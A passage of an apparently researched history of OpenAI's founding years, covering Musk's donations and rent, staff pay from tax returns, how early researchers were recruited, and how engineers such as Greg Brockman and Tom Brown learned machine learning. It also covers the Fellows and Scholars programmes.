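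In March 2024, OpenAI put Musk's total at "less than $45 million" and said that its other donors had together given over $90 million. The Musk figure is consistent with $38 million. OpenAI published it within a week of Musk's lawsuit and may have chosen $45 million as a safe upper limit.

Rent could also explain the gap. The $38 million combined quarterly donations with rent for the lab's offices, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. AP's *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings* (2026) dates the total to between December 2015 and May 2017. But according to a reporter's courtroom notes, reproduced in techyes' *Live updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s court battle*, Musk paid $3 million a year in rent for some period, "possibly through 2020". Rent at that rate from mid-2017 to the end of 2020 would be about $10 million, more than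 enough to cover the $7 million between the two figures. How much of the rent was a gift to OpenAI is a matter of judgement, because Musk leased the whole Pioneer Building and his brain-implant company Neuralink also used it, as TechRadar reported.

### Gifts in kind

The rent Musk covered for OpenAI may not appear in its reported income. A charity must report donated goods and shares at market value, but not the free use of premises or equipment. Cash Musk gave OpenAI for rent would count as income, but rent he paid directly to the landlord would not. OpenAI recorded $2.3 million of its own occupancy costs in 2018, so it was paying for at least part of its space by then.

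In August 2016 Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, delivered the first DGX-1, a $129,000 computer with eight GPUs built for deep learning, to OpenAI's office, and Musk publicly thanked him for donating it. But the only gift in kind on OpenAI's 2016 return is Altman's forgiven loan. OpenAI may have borrowed the computer or paid something for it, or its accountant may have overlooked it.

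Discounts on computing lowered OpenAI's costs but added nothing to its income. Amazon's cloud division was among the funders named at launch, and in September 2016 Altman told Musk by email that Microsoft was offering $60 million of computing for $10 million. After further negotiation, OpenAI and Microsoft announced a partnership that November that included a price reduction, according to Timelines Wiki. If the tax returns list computing at discounted prices, OpenAI used a good deal more of it than the dollar figures suggest, but the returns don't show how much more.

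In 2018 OpenAI reported $5.6 million of gifts in kind, including $5.0 million of publicly traded shares. Rich people commonly donate shares because they avoid tax on the gain. The other $600,000 was intellectual property, with no description in the return.

### What the best-paid staff earned

The table shows what OpenAI itself paid its best-paid staff in each calendar year, excluding benefits. A dash means that year's return does not list the person.

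| | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilya Sutskever | $1,900,000 | $748,908 | $175,000 |
| Ian Goodfellow | $808,243 | – | – |
| Pieter Abbeel | $425,000 | $658,077 | – |
| John Schulman | $275,000 | $718,728 | $541,667 |
| Durk Kingma | $172,917 | $545,833 | $385,128 |
| Greg Brockman | $175,000 | $264,201 | $175,000 |
| Jakub Pachocki | – | – | $416,667 |

Musk and Altman took no pay. The 2016 pay figures became news in April 2018, when Metz reported in the New York Times that AI researchers were earning more than $1 million even at a nonprofit. He noted that the three largest figures included signing bonuses, and that Goodfellow and Abbeel had worked only part of the year. The return lists a salary of $900,000 and a bonus of $1 million for Sutskever, a salary of $208,243 and a bonus of $600,000 for Goodfellow, and a salary of $175,000 and a bonus of $250,000 for Abbeel.

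Metz's headline was true of only one man in one year. No one on the later lists earned as much as $750,000, and by 2018 Sutskever earned less than half as much as Pachocki. Pay for the three big names made up 44% of all staff costs in 2016. That left an average of about $80,000, including benefits and payroll taxes, for each of the other 49 people on the payroll, many of whom were interns or had joined late in the year.

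OpenAI reported that its board set executive pay by looking at what comparable organisations paid. In its 2018 return, it also reported that nine people received more than $100,000. That count is too low, because total staff costs would then require the other 104 employees to have averaged about $98,000 each without anyone exceeding $100,000. The preparer probably counted only the nine people listed by name.

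### Cost per employee

Dividing staff costs by the number of staff gives a fairer idea of ordinary pay than the top salaries do, but the result depends on whether the headcount covers the whole year, as on the tax return, or a particular date.

| Year | Headcount used | Staff cost per person | Total spending per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 52, whole year | $136,000 | $216,000 |
| 2016 | 45, January 2017 | $157,000 | $250,000 |
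| 2017 | 99, whole year (second-hand) | $159,000 | $290,000 |
| 2017 | 55, July 2017 | $287,000 | $521,000 |
| 2018 | 113, whole year | $136,000 | $456,000 |
| 2018 | About 100, March 2019 | $154,000 | $515,000 |

The whole-year counts understate the cost per employee because they count a summer intern as a full employee. The January 2017 and March 2019 counts also understate it, though by less, because they come after a year of hiring. The July 2017 count is the only one from mid-year, so its figure of $287,000 is the most believable in the table.

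The averages for the other years are rough estimates. If the staff grew evenly from 9 to 45 during 2016, it averaged 27 people, who cost about $261,000 each. If it grew from about 70 to 100 in 2018, it averaged 85 people, who cost about $181,000 each. The drop makes sense if the lab was replacing highly paid people such as Goodfellow, Abbeel and Andrej Karpathy, who all left in 2017, with lower-paid ones, and was paying fewer signing bonuses. Metz put DeepMind's staff costs at $345,000 per employee in 2016. OpenAI's were lower, but the gap was much smaller than the $136,000 per employee from its own return suggests.

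### Arrangements outside the returns

Altman told the jury in 2026 that besides his $3.75 million he had given early employees equity that he held himself, worth "a multiple of that", according to Bloomberg. None of this is visible in the filings. On its 2016 return, OpenAI answered "no" when asked whether any listed officer or top earner had received pay for their OpenAI work from an unrelated person or organisation. That answer could still be correct if the shares went to employees not on the list or changed hands later, or if OpenAI regarded them as personal gifts. A promise of future shares in a company that did not yet exist would also be missing from the filings, because it cost the charity nothing in the year it was made.

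OpenAI's tax returns contain little about its corporate plans. Asked whether it owned a separate entity that tax law treats as part of its parent, OpenAI answered "no" on its 2016 return and "yes" on its 2018 return. So it had set up at least one subsidiary before it announced OpenAI LP, but the answer alone doesn't show what the subsidiary was for or what anyone had offered investors.

Among the donors, only Open Philanthropy published its reasons for giving at the time. It expected the main benefit of its grant to be a close relationship with the lab and a say in its safety work, rather than what the money would buy. OpenAI had asked for funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed general support instead. It also disclosed on its grant page that Holden Karnofsky, its executive director, shared a house with two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, and was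 engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

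## Emails and recollections: how the first researchers were recruited

The salaries on OpenAI's tax returns came out of bargaining that began before the lab had an office or any money. The evidence for this bargaining is emails the founders wrote at the time and accounts Brockman and Altman gave later. These sources agree fairly well on the order of events, but they are much weaker evidence of why recruits accepted, because nearly every statement about the recruits' motives comes from the people who were recruiting them.

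### The dinner in Menlo Park

In his first email to Musk about the lab, in May 2015, Altman proposed that Y Combinator start a "Manhattan Project for AI". He thought many of the top fifty or so people in the field would join, and he wanted them to get startup-like pay if the project worked. By late June he had scaled the plan down to seven to ten people in a spare building in Mountain View. He asked Musk to come by about once a month to talk to them, and wrote that Musk's public support would help with recruiting even if he had no time.

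In *My path to OpenAI*, Brockman recalled that Patrick Collison, who ran Stripe, had sent him to Altman for advice about leaving the company. Collison told Stratechery in 2026 that he had hoped Altman would talk Brockman out of it. Within five minutes, Altman said Brockman was ready to leave and mentioned that he was thinking of starting an AI lab. Brockman then began learning about deep learning. Two friends in the field, Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, gave him things to read, and he noticed that some of the smartest people he had known at college, such as Paul Christiano, now worked on AI. In June he asked Altman what the lab was for. Altman replied, "To build safe human-level AI", and Brockman decided to start his next company with him.

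Altman then arranged a dinner in Menlo Park. The guests included Amodei, Olah, Christiano, Sutskever, Musk and Brockman. Brockman has dated the dinner differently in three accounts. His blog post *My path to OpenAI* places it about a month after the June conversation, and another post, *#define CTO OpenAI*, places it in August. In *Greg Brockman*, a Lex Fridman Podcast episode recorded soon after OpenAI LP was announced, he said it was in July 2015. A dinner around the end of July would nearly fit all three.

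His accounts of the conversation differ a little too. In the blog post, the guests mostly discussed what kind of organisation could ensure AI was beneficial, and concluded that it had to be a nonprofit doing cutting-edge research. On the podcast, he recalled them spending the whole time on whether it was too late to start a lab with the best people. By 2015 many of those people had moved to big company labs, whose resources no newcomer could match. He thought a research lab needed five to ten people from the start, unlike an ordinary company, which two founders can start. In both versions the guests decided that starting a lab was "not obviously impossible". The idea of making it a nonprofit probably predated that evening, since Altman had proposed one to Musk in May.

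Of the four researchers Brockman named as guests, only Sutskever was among the nine staff OpenAI announced in December. Christiano and Amodei joined in 2016.

Altman drove Brockman back to San Francisco. In *Greg*, a blog post praising his co-founder, Altman recalled that Brockman asked questions for the first half of the drive, declared that he was in, and planned logistics for the rest. By Brockman's account, the lab would only happen if someone worked on it full time, so he volunteered. Altman and Musk both had other jobs, so the recruiting fell to him, although he was an engineer who would not retrain in machine learning for another three years. He researched each candidate's background, planned interviews in detail, followed up persistently and made the offers. He also ordered the supplies and let everyone work in his apartment, the lab's first office.

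### The gathering in Napa

If a lab needs five to ten people at once, each of them has a reason to wait for the others, because a researcher who left a job at Google for a lab that then attracted nobody else would be worse off. Summify, a machine-written summary of a podcast interview with Brockman, refers to a "symmetry problem", presumably this one.

Before he had made formal offers or settled the lab's structure, Brockman took the researchers he had identified to Napa, north of San Francisco, where they worked out a technical plan. Farnam Street's *Greg Brockman*, the web page for what appears to be the same interview, describes a three-step plan that OpenAI has followed for a decade. Tech Brew's *On OpenAI’s 5th birthday, we chatted with co-founder Greg Brockman* (2020) lists the steps as solving reinforcement learning, solving unsupervised learning (learning from unlabelled data), and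 gradually learning more complicated things.

Brockman dated the plan to November 2015. On 22 November he sent Musk the offer letter "we've been using", so if Napa came before any offers, it took place in the first three weeks of that month. He also remembers an idea from that month for a program that would take only the pixels on a screen as input and control only a keyboard and mouse, so that in principle it could do anything a person does at a computer. OpenAI tried this a year later with Universe.

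In November 2015 the plan probably mattered less than the fact that the candidates had met one another and could see who else was serious. Its first two steps were well-known open problems that Google and DeepMind were also working on, and the third is so loose that almost any successful lab could be said to have followed it.

### Sutskever's answer and the launch-day raise

In *#define CTO OpenAI*, Brockman wrote that after the dinner he and Altman still lacked a "technical visionary" for the team. Sutskever had impressed him at the dinner as a technical expert who could always discuss in detail what current systems could and couldn't do. The founders began to plan around Sutskever before he had committed. On 20 November Altman told Musk that the board would be the two of them and Sutskever. Two days later, Brockman mentioned that he, Altman and Sutskever were thinking of names for the lab.

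On 11 December, the day of the announcement, Musk was still asking whether Sutskever had "come back with a solid yes", and he offered to phone anyone who seemed uncertain. At 12:15, with the news due out at 1:30, Altman replied that Sutskever had just given his word.

Sutskever testified at the 2026 trial that Google had offered him $6 million, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Musk v. Altman trial week 3* (2026). He was recalling a figure from more than ten years earlier, but it has some support from the time. In February 2016, Brockman worried about what would happen if Google offered another candidate "the numbers they threw at Ilya".

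At 11:30 on the morning of OpenAI's launch, Altman wrote to Musk that he had just heard DeepMind would make everyone at OpenAI "massive counteroffers" the next day, and that its people had been cornering recruits at the NIPS conference. He proposed raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year before the offers arrived. The day after the launch, OpenAI raised founding salaries from $175,000 to $275,000. It told staff that it would look after them financially as the lab succeeded, and asked each of them to promise personally to ignore all counteroffers.

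It is unclear how hard DeepMind fought, since Altman was passing on something he had heard. The notes Brockman sent Musk ten weeks later include only one DeepMind offer, $250,000 a year in total to John Schulman, who thought he could easily push it to $300,000. That was good money but hardly massive. Still, the raise was a fairly cheap precaution. It cost about $600,000 a year for the six founding staff other than Brockman, Sutskever and Trevor Blackwell, who had special arrangements. That was less than a third of what OpenAI paid Sutskever in 2016.

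### What was in an offer

Musk had helped design the package. *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*, Field's list of trial exhibits for The Verge, describes a November 2015 exchange in which he proposed a salary plus bonuses that staff could convert into Y Combinator or SpaceX stock. He wrote that he could do more or less what he wanted with SpaceX stock because the company was private. He also offered the lab sensor data from Tesla's cars, which he thought was several orders of magnitude more than any other company had.

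By 21 February 2016, when Brockman asked Musk for guidance on pay, there were two standard packages.

| | Founding staff | New recruits |
|---|---|---|
| Salary | $275,000 | $175,000 |
| On top of salary | 0.25% of Y Combinator's stock, or a switch to the new recruits' bonus | Annual bonus of $125,000, or the equivalent in Y Combinator or SpaceX stock |
| Link to performance | None mentioned | Bonus could be zero, or well above $125,000 |

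Brockman had to value stock that nobody could sell for eight years. He discounted its eventual value by 20% for each year of waiting, which leaves about 17% after eight years. Stock worth $125,000 on that basis would have to be worth about $745,000 at the end, which he rounded to $750,000. He estimated that $125,000 would buy 0.12% of Y Combinator, so the founding staff's 0.25% would be worth about $260,000 at the discounted price and about $1.55 million after eight years. The calculation assumes that Y Combinator's value would grow by 25% a year. Brockman admitted to Musk that the undiscounted number "sounds a lot more impressive" and that the stock was hard to value.

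Altman had also planned an unusual bylaw requiring the board's consent before the lab released any technology that might endanger humanity. The researchers' contracts would refer to this rule.

### February 2016: urgency and the price of talent

On 19 February 2016, Musk wrote to Sutskever, Brockman and Altman that DeepMind's chance of succeeding was rising every year and would probably pass 10% within two or three years. He wanted a "high sense of urgency" and a significant result in six to nine months. The result was meant to help with recruiting. He wrote that it didn't have to be a huge breakthrough, only enough for key talent around the world to take notice.

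Sutskever answered about ten hours later and accepted the deadline. Musk had been surprised that researchers were taking so long to teach machines concepts, and thought the answer might be to link up a large number of networks. Sutskever replied that concepts were one problem among several. Programs also had to learn without labels, carry over what they had learned from one task to another, and keep learning over their lifetimes, and they were still "doing pretty badly with language". He believed that the field was short of key ideas, that top people produce such ideas, and that big clusters were "very worth getting" but less important. He was confident of a conventionally significant result by Musk's deadline because the people they already had were very good, but he thought a result that changed the field would be harder and riskier.

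OpenAI published this exchange with two passages of Musk's email blacked out. One directly follows his remarks about linking networks, so he may have had a more specific technical proposal than the published text shows.

Sutskever's argument implied that a lab with limited money should spend it on people first. Two days later, Brockman asked how much to offer two candidates. Andrew Tulloch was making $800,000 a year at Facebook, much of it in stock, and was very close to accepting but worried about the pay cut. Ian Goodfellow was at Google. Brockman considered Goodfellow and Alex Graves the two best scientists OpenAI didn't have, but he had written off Graves as a "DeepMind loyalist". Goodfellow had said money wasn't his main concern, but he wanted to be sure he could buy a house in the Bay Area. Brockman asked whether it still made sense to offer everyone roughly the same salary, and suggested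 signing bonuses.

Musk replied "Let's go higher", even if that meant revisiting existing staff's pay. He wrote that either OpenAI got the best people in the world or DeepMind would whip them.

Goodfellow joined that spring with a signing bonus of $600,000, the same amount Google had been giving him in stock each year. Tulloch was not among the newcomers OpenAI introduced over the following year. OpenAI paid interns $9,000 a month, while Google paid about $11,000 and Facebook paid $9,000 plus free housing. Brockman thought the lab might have lost a candidate because of the difference.

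### Mission, colleagues or pay

The parties to the lawsuit chose these emails while arguing about whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission, so emails about the mission were more likely to surface than emails about a candidate's finances. No recruit wrote any of these emails while still weighing an offer, so the best evidence of recruits' motives is what they turned down.

| Researcher | Rival's pay or offer | OpenAI's terms | Outcome |
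|---|---|---|---|
| Ilya Sutskever | $6 million (Google) | $1.9 million paid in 2016, including bonus | Joined |
| Wojciech Zaremba | About $1.25 million a year (Facebook, verbal) | $275,000 plus stock | Joined |
| Ian Goodfellow | $765,000 a year (Google) | $275,000 plus stock and a $600,000 signing bonus | Joined, left after eleven months |
| Andrew Tulloch | $800,000 a year (Facebook) | Standard terms for new recruits | Not among the announced staff |
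| John Schulman | $250,000 a year (DeepMind) | $275,000 plus stock | Joined |

Brockman told the Lex Fridman Podcast that people joined because they believed so strongly in the mission, and Zaremba's case best supports this. Even if OpenAI's stock is valued at Brockman's full discounted price and treated as an annual grant, Zaremba's package was worth about $535,000, less than half of Facebook's offer. Facebook's offer was only verbal, so the real sum might have been lower, but it would have had to fall by more than half to change the conclusion. There is no sign that OpenAI tried to match it. Sutskever gave up more than Zaremba in dollar terms.

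Belief in the mission didn't keep everyone at OpenAI for long. Goodfellow went back to Google within a year. Musk himself hired Karpathy away to Tesla in June 2017 and, according to Field, wrote in an email, "The OpenAI guys are gonna want to kill me." The founders didn't rely on the mission alone. On launch day, Altman told Musk he thought it motivated all the staff, and in the same message proposed giving each of them a six-figure raise.

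There is good evidence that researchers cared who their colleagues would be. Brockman thought a lab was impossible without a critical mass of researchers, and he held the Napa gathering before making offers. On launch day, Musk was worried about one recruit's answer. Audioboom's *The Founding of OpenAI*, notes to an interview with the author Keach Hagey, presents Sutskever's move from Google as a signal of the lab's potential. But if researchers had only wanted the strongest colleagues, most of them would have stayed at Google or gone to DeepMind. Musk told the new staff on their first day that they were "outmanned and outgunned by a ridiculous margin". So the wish for good colleagues explains why people were willing to move together better than it explains why they wanted to leave their jobs. OpenAI also kept growing after Goodfellow, Karpathy and Abbeel left in 2017, which would be odd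 if the others had come mainly to work with its best-known researchers.

In private, the founders discussed pay more than any other reason for joining, though it was the explanation they liked least in public. The table suggests that pay mattered a great deal to some people. Schulman took no pay cut by choosing OpenAI over DeepMind, at least once OpenAI had raised his salary, so his choice isn't evidence of sacrifice. Tulloch liked the lab but worried about the money, and he apparently didn't join. Goodfellow said money was secondary, but he still received a bonus that replaced a year of his Google stock. Pay can't explain why Sutskever and Zaremba joined, since both could have earned far more elsewhere.

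The simplest explanation that fits all five is that people accepted less money for the mission and the chance to work with other good researchers, but each had a limit. Sutskever and Zaremba were evidently willing to give up a lot, and Tulloch less. This is only a reasonable guess, because it rests on five people, and the offers to two of them are known only from a conversation or from testimony ten years later.

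Musk had already suggested a way to avoid the bidding, by recruiting people before Google would offer them a million dollars. In his launch-day email, he advised the staff to look closely at people who were "obviously brilliant" but hadn't finished a graduate or even an undergraduate degree. He added that it was better to have them join "before they achieve a breakthrough".

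## Engineers' own accounts: how people without research training got in and learned

Hiring good software engineers let OpenAI avoid the bidding war for researchers. Most of the newcomers it announced in January 2017 came from engineering jobs and had done no machine-learning research. A few people who joined this way, or through the training programmes OpenAI started in 2018, have described how they did it. They are frank about their failures, but all of them had got in by the time they wrote.

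### Equal standing

In his 2019 blog post *How I became a machine learning practitioner*, Brockman called it a founding principle of OpenAI that "we value research and engineering equally". He reasoned that the lab needed both because it wanted to build working systems that could do previously impossible things. He estimated that 25% of the team mainly used software skills, 25% mainly used machine learning, and 50% did a mixture.

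These shares describe people's daily work, not their backgrounds. The mixed group included engineers who had picked up machine learning and researchers who wrote a lot of systems code. Brockman's examples of the mixture were Jakub Pachocki and Szymon Sidor, who had doubted the common view inside OpenAI that reinforcement learning didn't scale, and had then written the software that scaled it. With a staff of about 100 in March 2019, the estimate would mean roughly 25, 25 and 50 people. The true numbers were probably smaller, since the estimate doesn't count operations, policy or communications staff.

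It is less certain how far back the principle goes. In an interview at a software developers' conference, published by AI Engineer (2025), Brockman repeated that the lab had valued engineers and researchers as partners from the beginning. But he also recalled that when OpenAI started, he had expected research scientists with PhDs to come up with ideas and test them. The founders may well have respected engineers from the start without realising how much of the work would be engineering. The principle also did not apply to the highest pay, since the three large signing bonuses on the 2016 tax return all went to researchers.

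### Brockman's three years of putting it off

Brockman had long wanted to work on AI. He spent part of a gap year after high school writing a chatbot that could talk convincingly about the weather but little else. At college he asked a professor of language processing for a research project and got one on parse trees (diagrams of a sentence's grammar). He wanted a machine that learned, so he gave up and went into web startups. In 2015, after leaving Stripe, he built a computer from graphics cards he had bought online and planned to compete on Kaggle, a website that hosts contests to make the most accurate predictions from a dataset.

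He therefore arrived at OpenAI as a keen amateur, and by his own account he made little progress in machine learning for three years. His software skills were in demand from the first day, so he kept postponing studying it. He helped build Gym and then Universe. As Universe wound down, the team chose Dota 2 and needed someone to connect the game to a learning program.

OpenAI didn't have Dota's source code. Brockman found a way out of the restricted environment in which the game runs add-on scripts, wrote a server that could control the game from outside, and copied out the state of the game as it changed. He then wrote a Python library so researchers could use the system without knowing how it worked. He loved the work and his colleagues' excitement at each obstacle he got past, but he "felt half blind". At Stripe he had known the whole product and could fix a problem wherever it was easiest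 to fix, while on Dota he sometimes solved a hard software problem that a small change to the machine learning would have avoided.

In July 2017, with the software stable, he started a machine-learning project of his own in behavioural cloning, which means training a network on recordings of people playing until it can predict what the player does next. Most of his mistakes were in basic laboratory practice. He wasn't always sure which version of his code had produced a given result. He would need to compare a run with one from the week before that he hadn't saved properly. He also kept finding small bugs that had been corrupting his results. Whenever colleagues remarked on how hard behavioural cloning from human data was, he told them that he was a newbie and that his trouble probably reflected his abilities more than the difficulty of the problem.

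Brockman's code was part of the Dota program for a while. His colleague Jie Tang used it as a starting point for creep blocking, in which a player walks in front of his own side's computer-controlled soldiers to slow them down. Tang then improved the behaviour with reinforcement learning, and soon got better results without Brockman's code. Brockman never tried machine learning on Dota again.

### Three months as a beginner

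Brockman made his second attempt more than a year later. In August 2018, OpenAI's program lost two games at The International, the main Dota championship. The team believed the program mostly needed more training, which left Brockman with less to do. In November he decided to risk three months on studying.

He set out to build a chatbot and worked through the language modules of OpenAI's Fellows curriculum. He wrote and trained two language models, which are networks that predict the next word of a text. One was an LSTM, an older design that reads a word at a time and carries forward a running summary. The other was a Transformer, which can refer back to all the earlier words directly. He also studied information theory and read papers line by line until he had absorbed them. The work was slow, he never got into the flow he was used to when programming, and he wasn't confident that he would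 ever be good at it. He says it helped that he was in a new relationship with someone who made him feel it was all right to fail. He spent much of their first holiday season together studying.

A piece of engineering changed things. Brockman had further trained GPT-1, the language model OpenAI released in 2018, on collections of chat messages. He added simple code to generate replies, but it became painfully slow as the replies got longer.

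A simple generator runs the whole text through the network again for every new word. For a 100-word reply, it processes 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050 words, not counting the message it answers. If the program instead caches (stores) its intermediate results for the earlier words, it needs to process only about 100. The saving grows with length, since a reply ten times as long takes the simple generator about a hundred times as much work.

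To add caching, Brockman had to change every part of a model that other people had written, which he had been too timid to do on Dota. He threw out several attempts because they became too complicated to hold in his head. A few days later he had a working version and understood how the whole model fitted together, down to small matters of style.

After the three months, Brockman began a proper project, with Pachocki and Sutskever as advisers. The early results were good enough that Pachocki and Sidor joined it full-time. In 2019 Brockman said he was starting to feel competent. He could concentrate on machine learning for about 75% as many hours as he had once been able to code, and he still needed practice with skills such as choosing a network's starting weights and deciding how the size of weight adjustments should change during training.

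Brockman blamed his slow start on a mental block. He knew from OpenAI's training programmes that engineers with solid linear algebra and probability could make the change in a few months, but he had persuaded himself that he was an exception, and he was unwilling to be a beginner again. His explanation is plausible, since he gave up in July 2017 despite having expert colleagues around him.

Brockman's circumstances, as well as his attitude, changed between the two attempts. In 2017 he was learning on a live project, weeks before the program's public match against professionals on 11 August, and any contribution he made had to beat what Tang could do. In 2018 he had three clear months, a goal nobody else depended on, and a curriculum that probably didn't exist the year before. An engineer at an ordinary company might have as much courage as Brockman without these advantages. Brockman himself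 says he was "incredibly lucky" to have the experts around him in the last stage.

### Tom Brown and the StarCraft job

Tom Brown, who later led the engineering of GPT-3, was not one of OpenAI's founders. He recalled, in remarks reported by the news agency IANS (2026), that in 2014 a few friends told him machines might reach human-level intelligence within their lifetimes. It sounded crazy to him, but he thought it would be the most important event in human history if it happened, so he began teaching himself about AI. OpenAI started about a year later. He knew some of the people involved, asked whether he could help, and joined "to do engineering work".

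Brown remembers being "basically" one of the first twenty employees. OpenAI had already introduced 27 people when it introduced him in January 2017, so he may have started months earlier or rounded the number down.

Brown had also studied full-time before he asked. According to Summify's *Anthropic Co-founder* (2025), a machine-written summary of a podcast interview, he left his startup, Grouper, and worked on his own projects for a while, then committed six months to machine-learning courses, Kaggle projects and the underlying mathematics. His friends were sceptical of the plan at first, and he doubted himself, partly because of a poor mark in linear algebra. Lightcone Podcast's *Anthropic Co-founder* (2025) gives the mark as a B-minus.

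His six months of study did not get him a research job. He offered to help with tasks such as building an environment for StarCraft, a strategy game, so that a learning program could play it. Brockman did the same kind of work on Dota, and a strong programmer could do it while knowing little machine learning. The study probably helped him understand what the researchers wanted from this work, and showed that he was serious.

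Brown then took a role closer to research at Google Brain. The Org's *Tom Brown*, a profile in a directory of company staff, lists a period there in which he worked with Ian Goodfellow's group on ways of attacking and defending machine-learning systems. This must have come after his first period at OpenAI, since he had joined OpenAI from a startup and his own studies. He later returned to OpenAI, where his part in GPT-3, released in 2020, was again mainly engineering, including moving the work from Google's specialised chips to GPUs and using far more of them.

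In a post on X about Brockman's essay, Brown called learning machine-learning engineering "a long slog" even for programmers as good as Brockman, for two reasons. An ordinary programmer finds out within seconds whether a change works, but in machine learning it takes minutes or days. Errors are also often silent. A mistake in a web application tends to crash it or produce something obviously wrong, whereas a mistake in training code may only make the network learn a little worse, with no sign of which line is at fault. Brockman's bugs in July 2017 were of this kind. The loss of quick, certain feedback seems a better explanation than the difficulty of the mathematics for why experienced engineers found the change so unpleasant, given that Brown managed with a B-minus in the relevant subject.

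### The Fellows and Scholars programmes

In 2018 OpenAI made a formal version of what Brown had arranged for himself. It opened applications for Scholars in March and advertised for its second group of Fellows in May.

| | Fellows | Scholars |
|---|---|---|
| Who could apply | People without a formal background in AI; students in the middle of a degree had to apply for internships | Members of groups underrepresented in science and engineering, with the right to work in the US |
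| What they needed | Past projects or a lot of self-study | Calculus, linear algebra and Python |
| Length | Six months | Three months |
| Pay | Similar to a selective Bay Area software internship | $7,500 a month, plus $25,000 of credit for Amazon's cloud computers |
| Place | Inside an OpenAI research team | Anywhere in a US time zone |
| Study | Two months of set curriculum and a research proposal, then four months on the project | Self-directed, with at least an hour a week with a mentor, a weekly blog post and a public project |
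| Places filled from the 2018 calls | Six in summer, six in autumn | Eight in summer |

*OpenAI Fellows Fall 2018* (Schiavo, Mordatch and Schulman, 2018) gave priority to applicants who could join the lab full-time afterwards, but gave no figure for the Fellows' pay. OpenAI's interns earned $9,000 a month in early 2016, so six months as a Fellow probably paid more than $50,000.

Hall (2018) announced in *OpenAI Fellows Summer 2018* that "a number" of the six summer Fellows would become full-time technical staff, and OpenAI hired all six autumn Fellows (OpenAI, 2019). If "a number" means at least two, then at least eight of the twelve stayed at OpenAI. That is a high rate for a training programme, but the lab had selected people who were free to stay.

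OpenAI described each of these Fellows as having gone from machine-learning beginner to core contributor in six months. Their projects were real research. Sam McCandlish studied the tradeoff between how much experience and how much training time a program needs to reach a given score, and found it predictable. Yilun Du worked on energy-based models, networks that learn to give plausible images a better score than implausible ones. A computer can then make a picture by starting from noise and adjusting it until the score is good. Du wrote on Hall's page that his samples were much better than those of other leading models of a related type.

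The word "beginner" needs some qualification. The summer group had backgrounds in genetics, software engineering, physics and theoretical computer science, and the autumn group in classical music, statistics and mathematics. When OpenAI advertised for a third group in October 2018, it asked for scientists and researchers with "previous research project experience". So the programme suited a physicist who had never trained a neural network at least as well as it suited a programmer who had never done research. Someone like Brown in 2015 might have found it harder to pass the Fellows' interview than to get an offer to build a StarCraft environment.

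The Scholars programme had lower requirements than existing fellowships and residencies and was open to more people. OpenAI (2018) explained that the existing programmes required a longer commitment and some machine-learning experience, and that people with families couldn't always move to the Bay Area. It also described the idea that AI work requires a PhD as a common myth, and said many of its own employees didn't have one. The stipends cost $180,000 in total, about a third of what OpenAI paid John Schulman that year.

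More than 700 people applied for the eight places. OpenAI scored every application against the same criteria and chose people with varied backgrounds. Sophia Arakelyan had been a professional ballerina and then a business reporter in Moscow. Holly Grimm was a software developer and painter, and Hannah Davis wrote programs that turned novels into music. Christine Payne, by contrast, had graduated from Princeton as co-valedictorian with a degree in physics, then studied neuroscience and medicine at Stanford. Munashe Shumba had a degree from Brown University, had worked at Goldman Sachs and Google, and had just founded an AI company.

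Nadja Rhodes, a software engineer at Microsoft, had joined an effort to apply machine learning to the note-taking program OneNote. She had tried other companies' AI training schemes without success before OpenAI accepted her, according to Synced (2018). She had no known contacts at the lab. For her project she built a program that writes music commentary from the measured attributes of a song on Spotify. So many people asked her how to get in that she wrote *Advice on OpenAI Scholars* (2018) to share what she had learned and what she wished she had done differently.

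All eight Scholars finished, and OpenAI reported in September 2018 that they were going on to work or teach in machine learning. It didn't say how many it had hired. In its call for the next group that October, OpenAI (2018) wrote that some of the first had joined the lab, and it promised the new Scholars a job interview at the end. Payne probably joined the lab, since she appears as a mentor on OpenAI's page for the 2020 Scholars, though OpenAI had also used outside mentors. The second group was almost as hard to get into as the first, with 550 applicants for eight places, according to OpenAI (2019).

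In 2018, OpenAI published part of the Fellows' curriculum online as *Spinning Up in Deep RL*, a free reinforcement learning course with code examples and exercises.

### How far the success stories generalise

The engineers who have told their stories at length went to some of the best universities in the world. Brockman attended Harvard and MIT, though he left both without a degree. Brown has a master's from MIT that combined computer science with the study of the brain. They also had good contacts. Brockman told Stratechery that many of the people he had looked up to at a national maths camp now work at OpenAI, and Brown had friends who were talking about human-level AI in 2014, when few programmers were.

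As a group, the lab's engineers had slightly less exclusive backgrounds than the ones who became well known. Of the nine engineers in the January 2017 list without a machine-learning research background, four had studied at MIT or Stanford and at least three at other universities. All nine had built software at a startup or a technology company, and several had led other engineers. Attending a famous university evidently helped, perhaps most through the friends people made there, but OpenAI didn't require it.

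Nobody has published how many good engineers tried and failed, which would be a more useful figure. At least 690 people applied to be Scholars in 2018 and didn't get a place. Any essays they wrote about it have not become part of OpenAI's history, nor have any by engineers who joined but never took to the work. If Brockman had left OpenAI at the end of 2017, he would presumably not have written a post about his attempt at behavioural cloning either.

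Brockman gives the only estimate of how often engineers succeed in entering the field. In his 2019 essay he told readers that they could become deep-learning practitioners if they wanted to, and that "You're probably not an exception either". But three years later, *It's time to become an ML engineer* put the success rate at about 50-50. He thought success depended mostly on a kind of humility. The engineers who succeeded were happy to be wrong, weren't afraid of not knowing something, and didn't push a solution that colleagues resisted until they knew the field well enough to be sure of it. He may be right, although it is easier to see humility in engineers who have already succeeded.

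He thought engineers with no machine-learning background could contribute from the day they joined, so the 50-50 odds must refer to whether they went on to thrive. Both posts also end with an invitation to apply to OpenAI, so he had little reason to understate the odds. Since he was mostly watching people a selective lab had already hired, an engineer outside it should probably assume no better than even odds.

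## Accounts of staff in communications, policy, operations and oversight

Some of the people who shaped OpenAI in its early years worked mainly outside research and engineering. They dealt with the press, ran the office, advised the founders, spoke to governments or sat on the board. Interviews, court testimony or published announcements give a reasonable picture of the backgrounds and work of five of them.

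| Arrival | Staff at the time | Person | Previous job | First task | Later role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2016 | About 20 | Shivon Zilis | Venture capitalist | Unpaid advice | Go-between with Musk; director from 2020 to 2023 |
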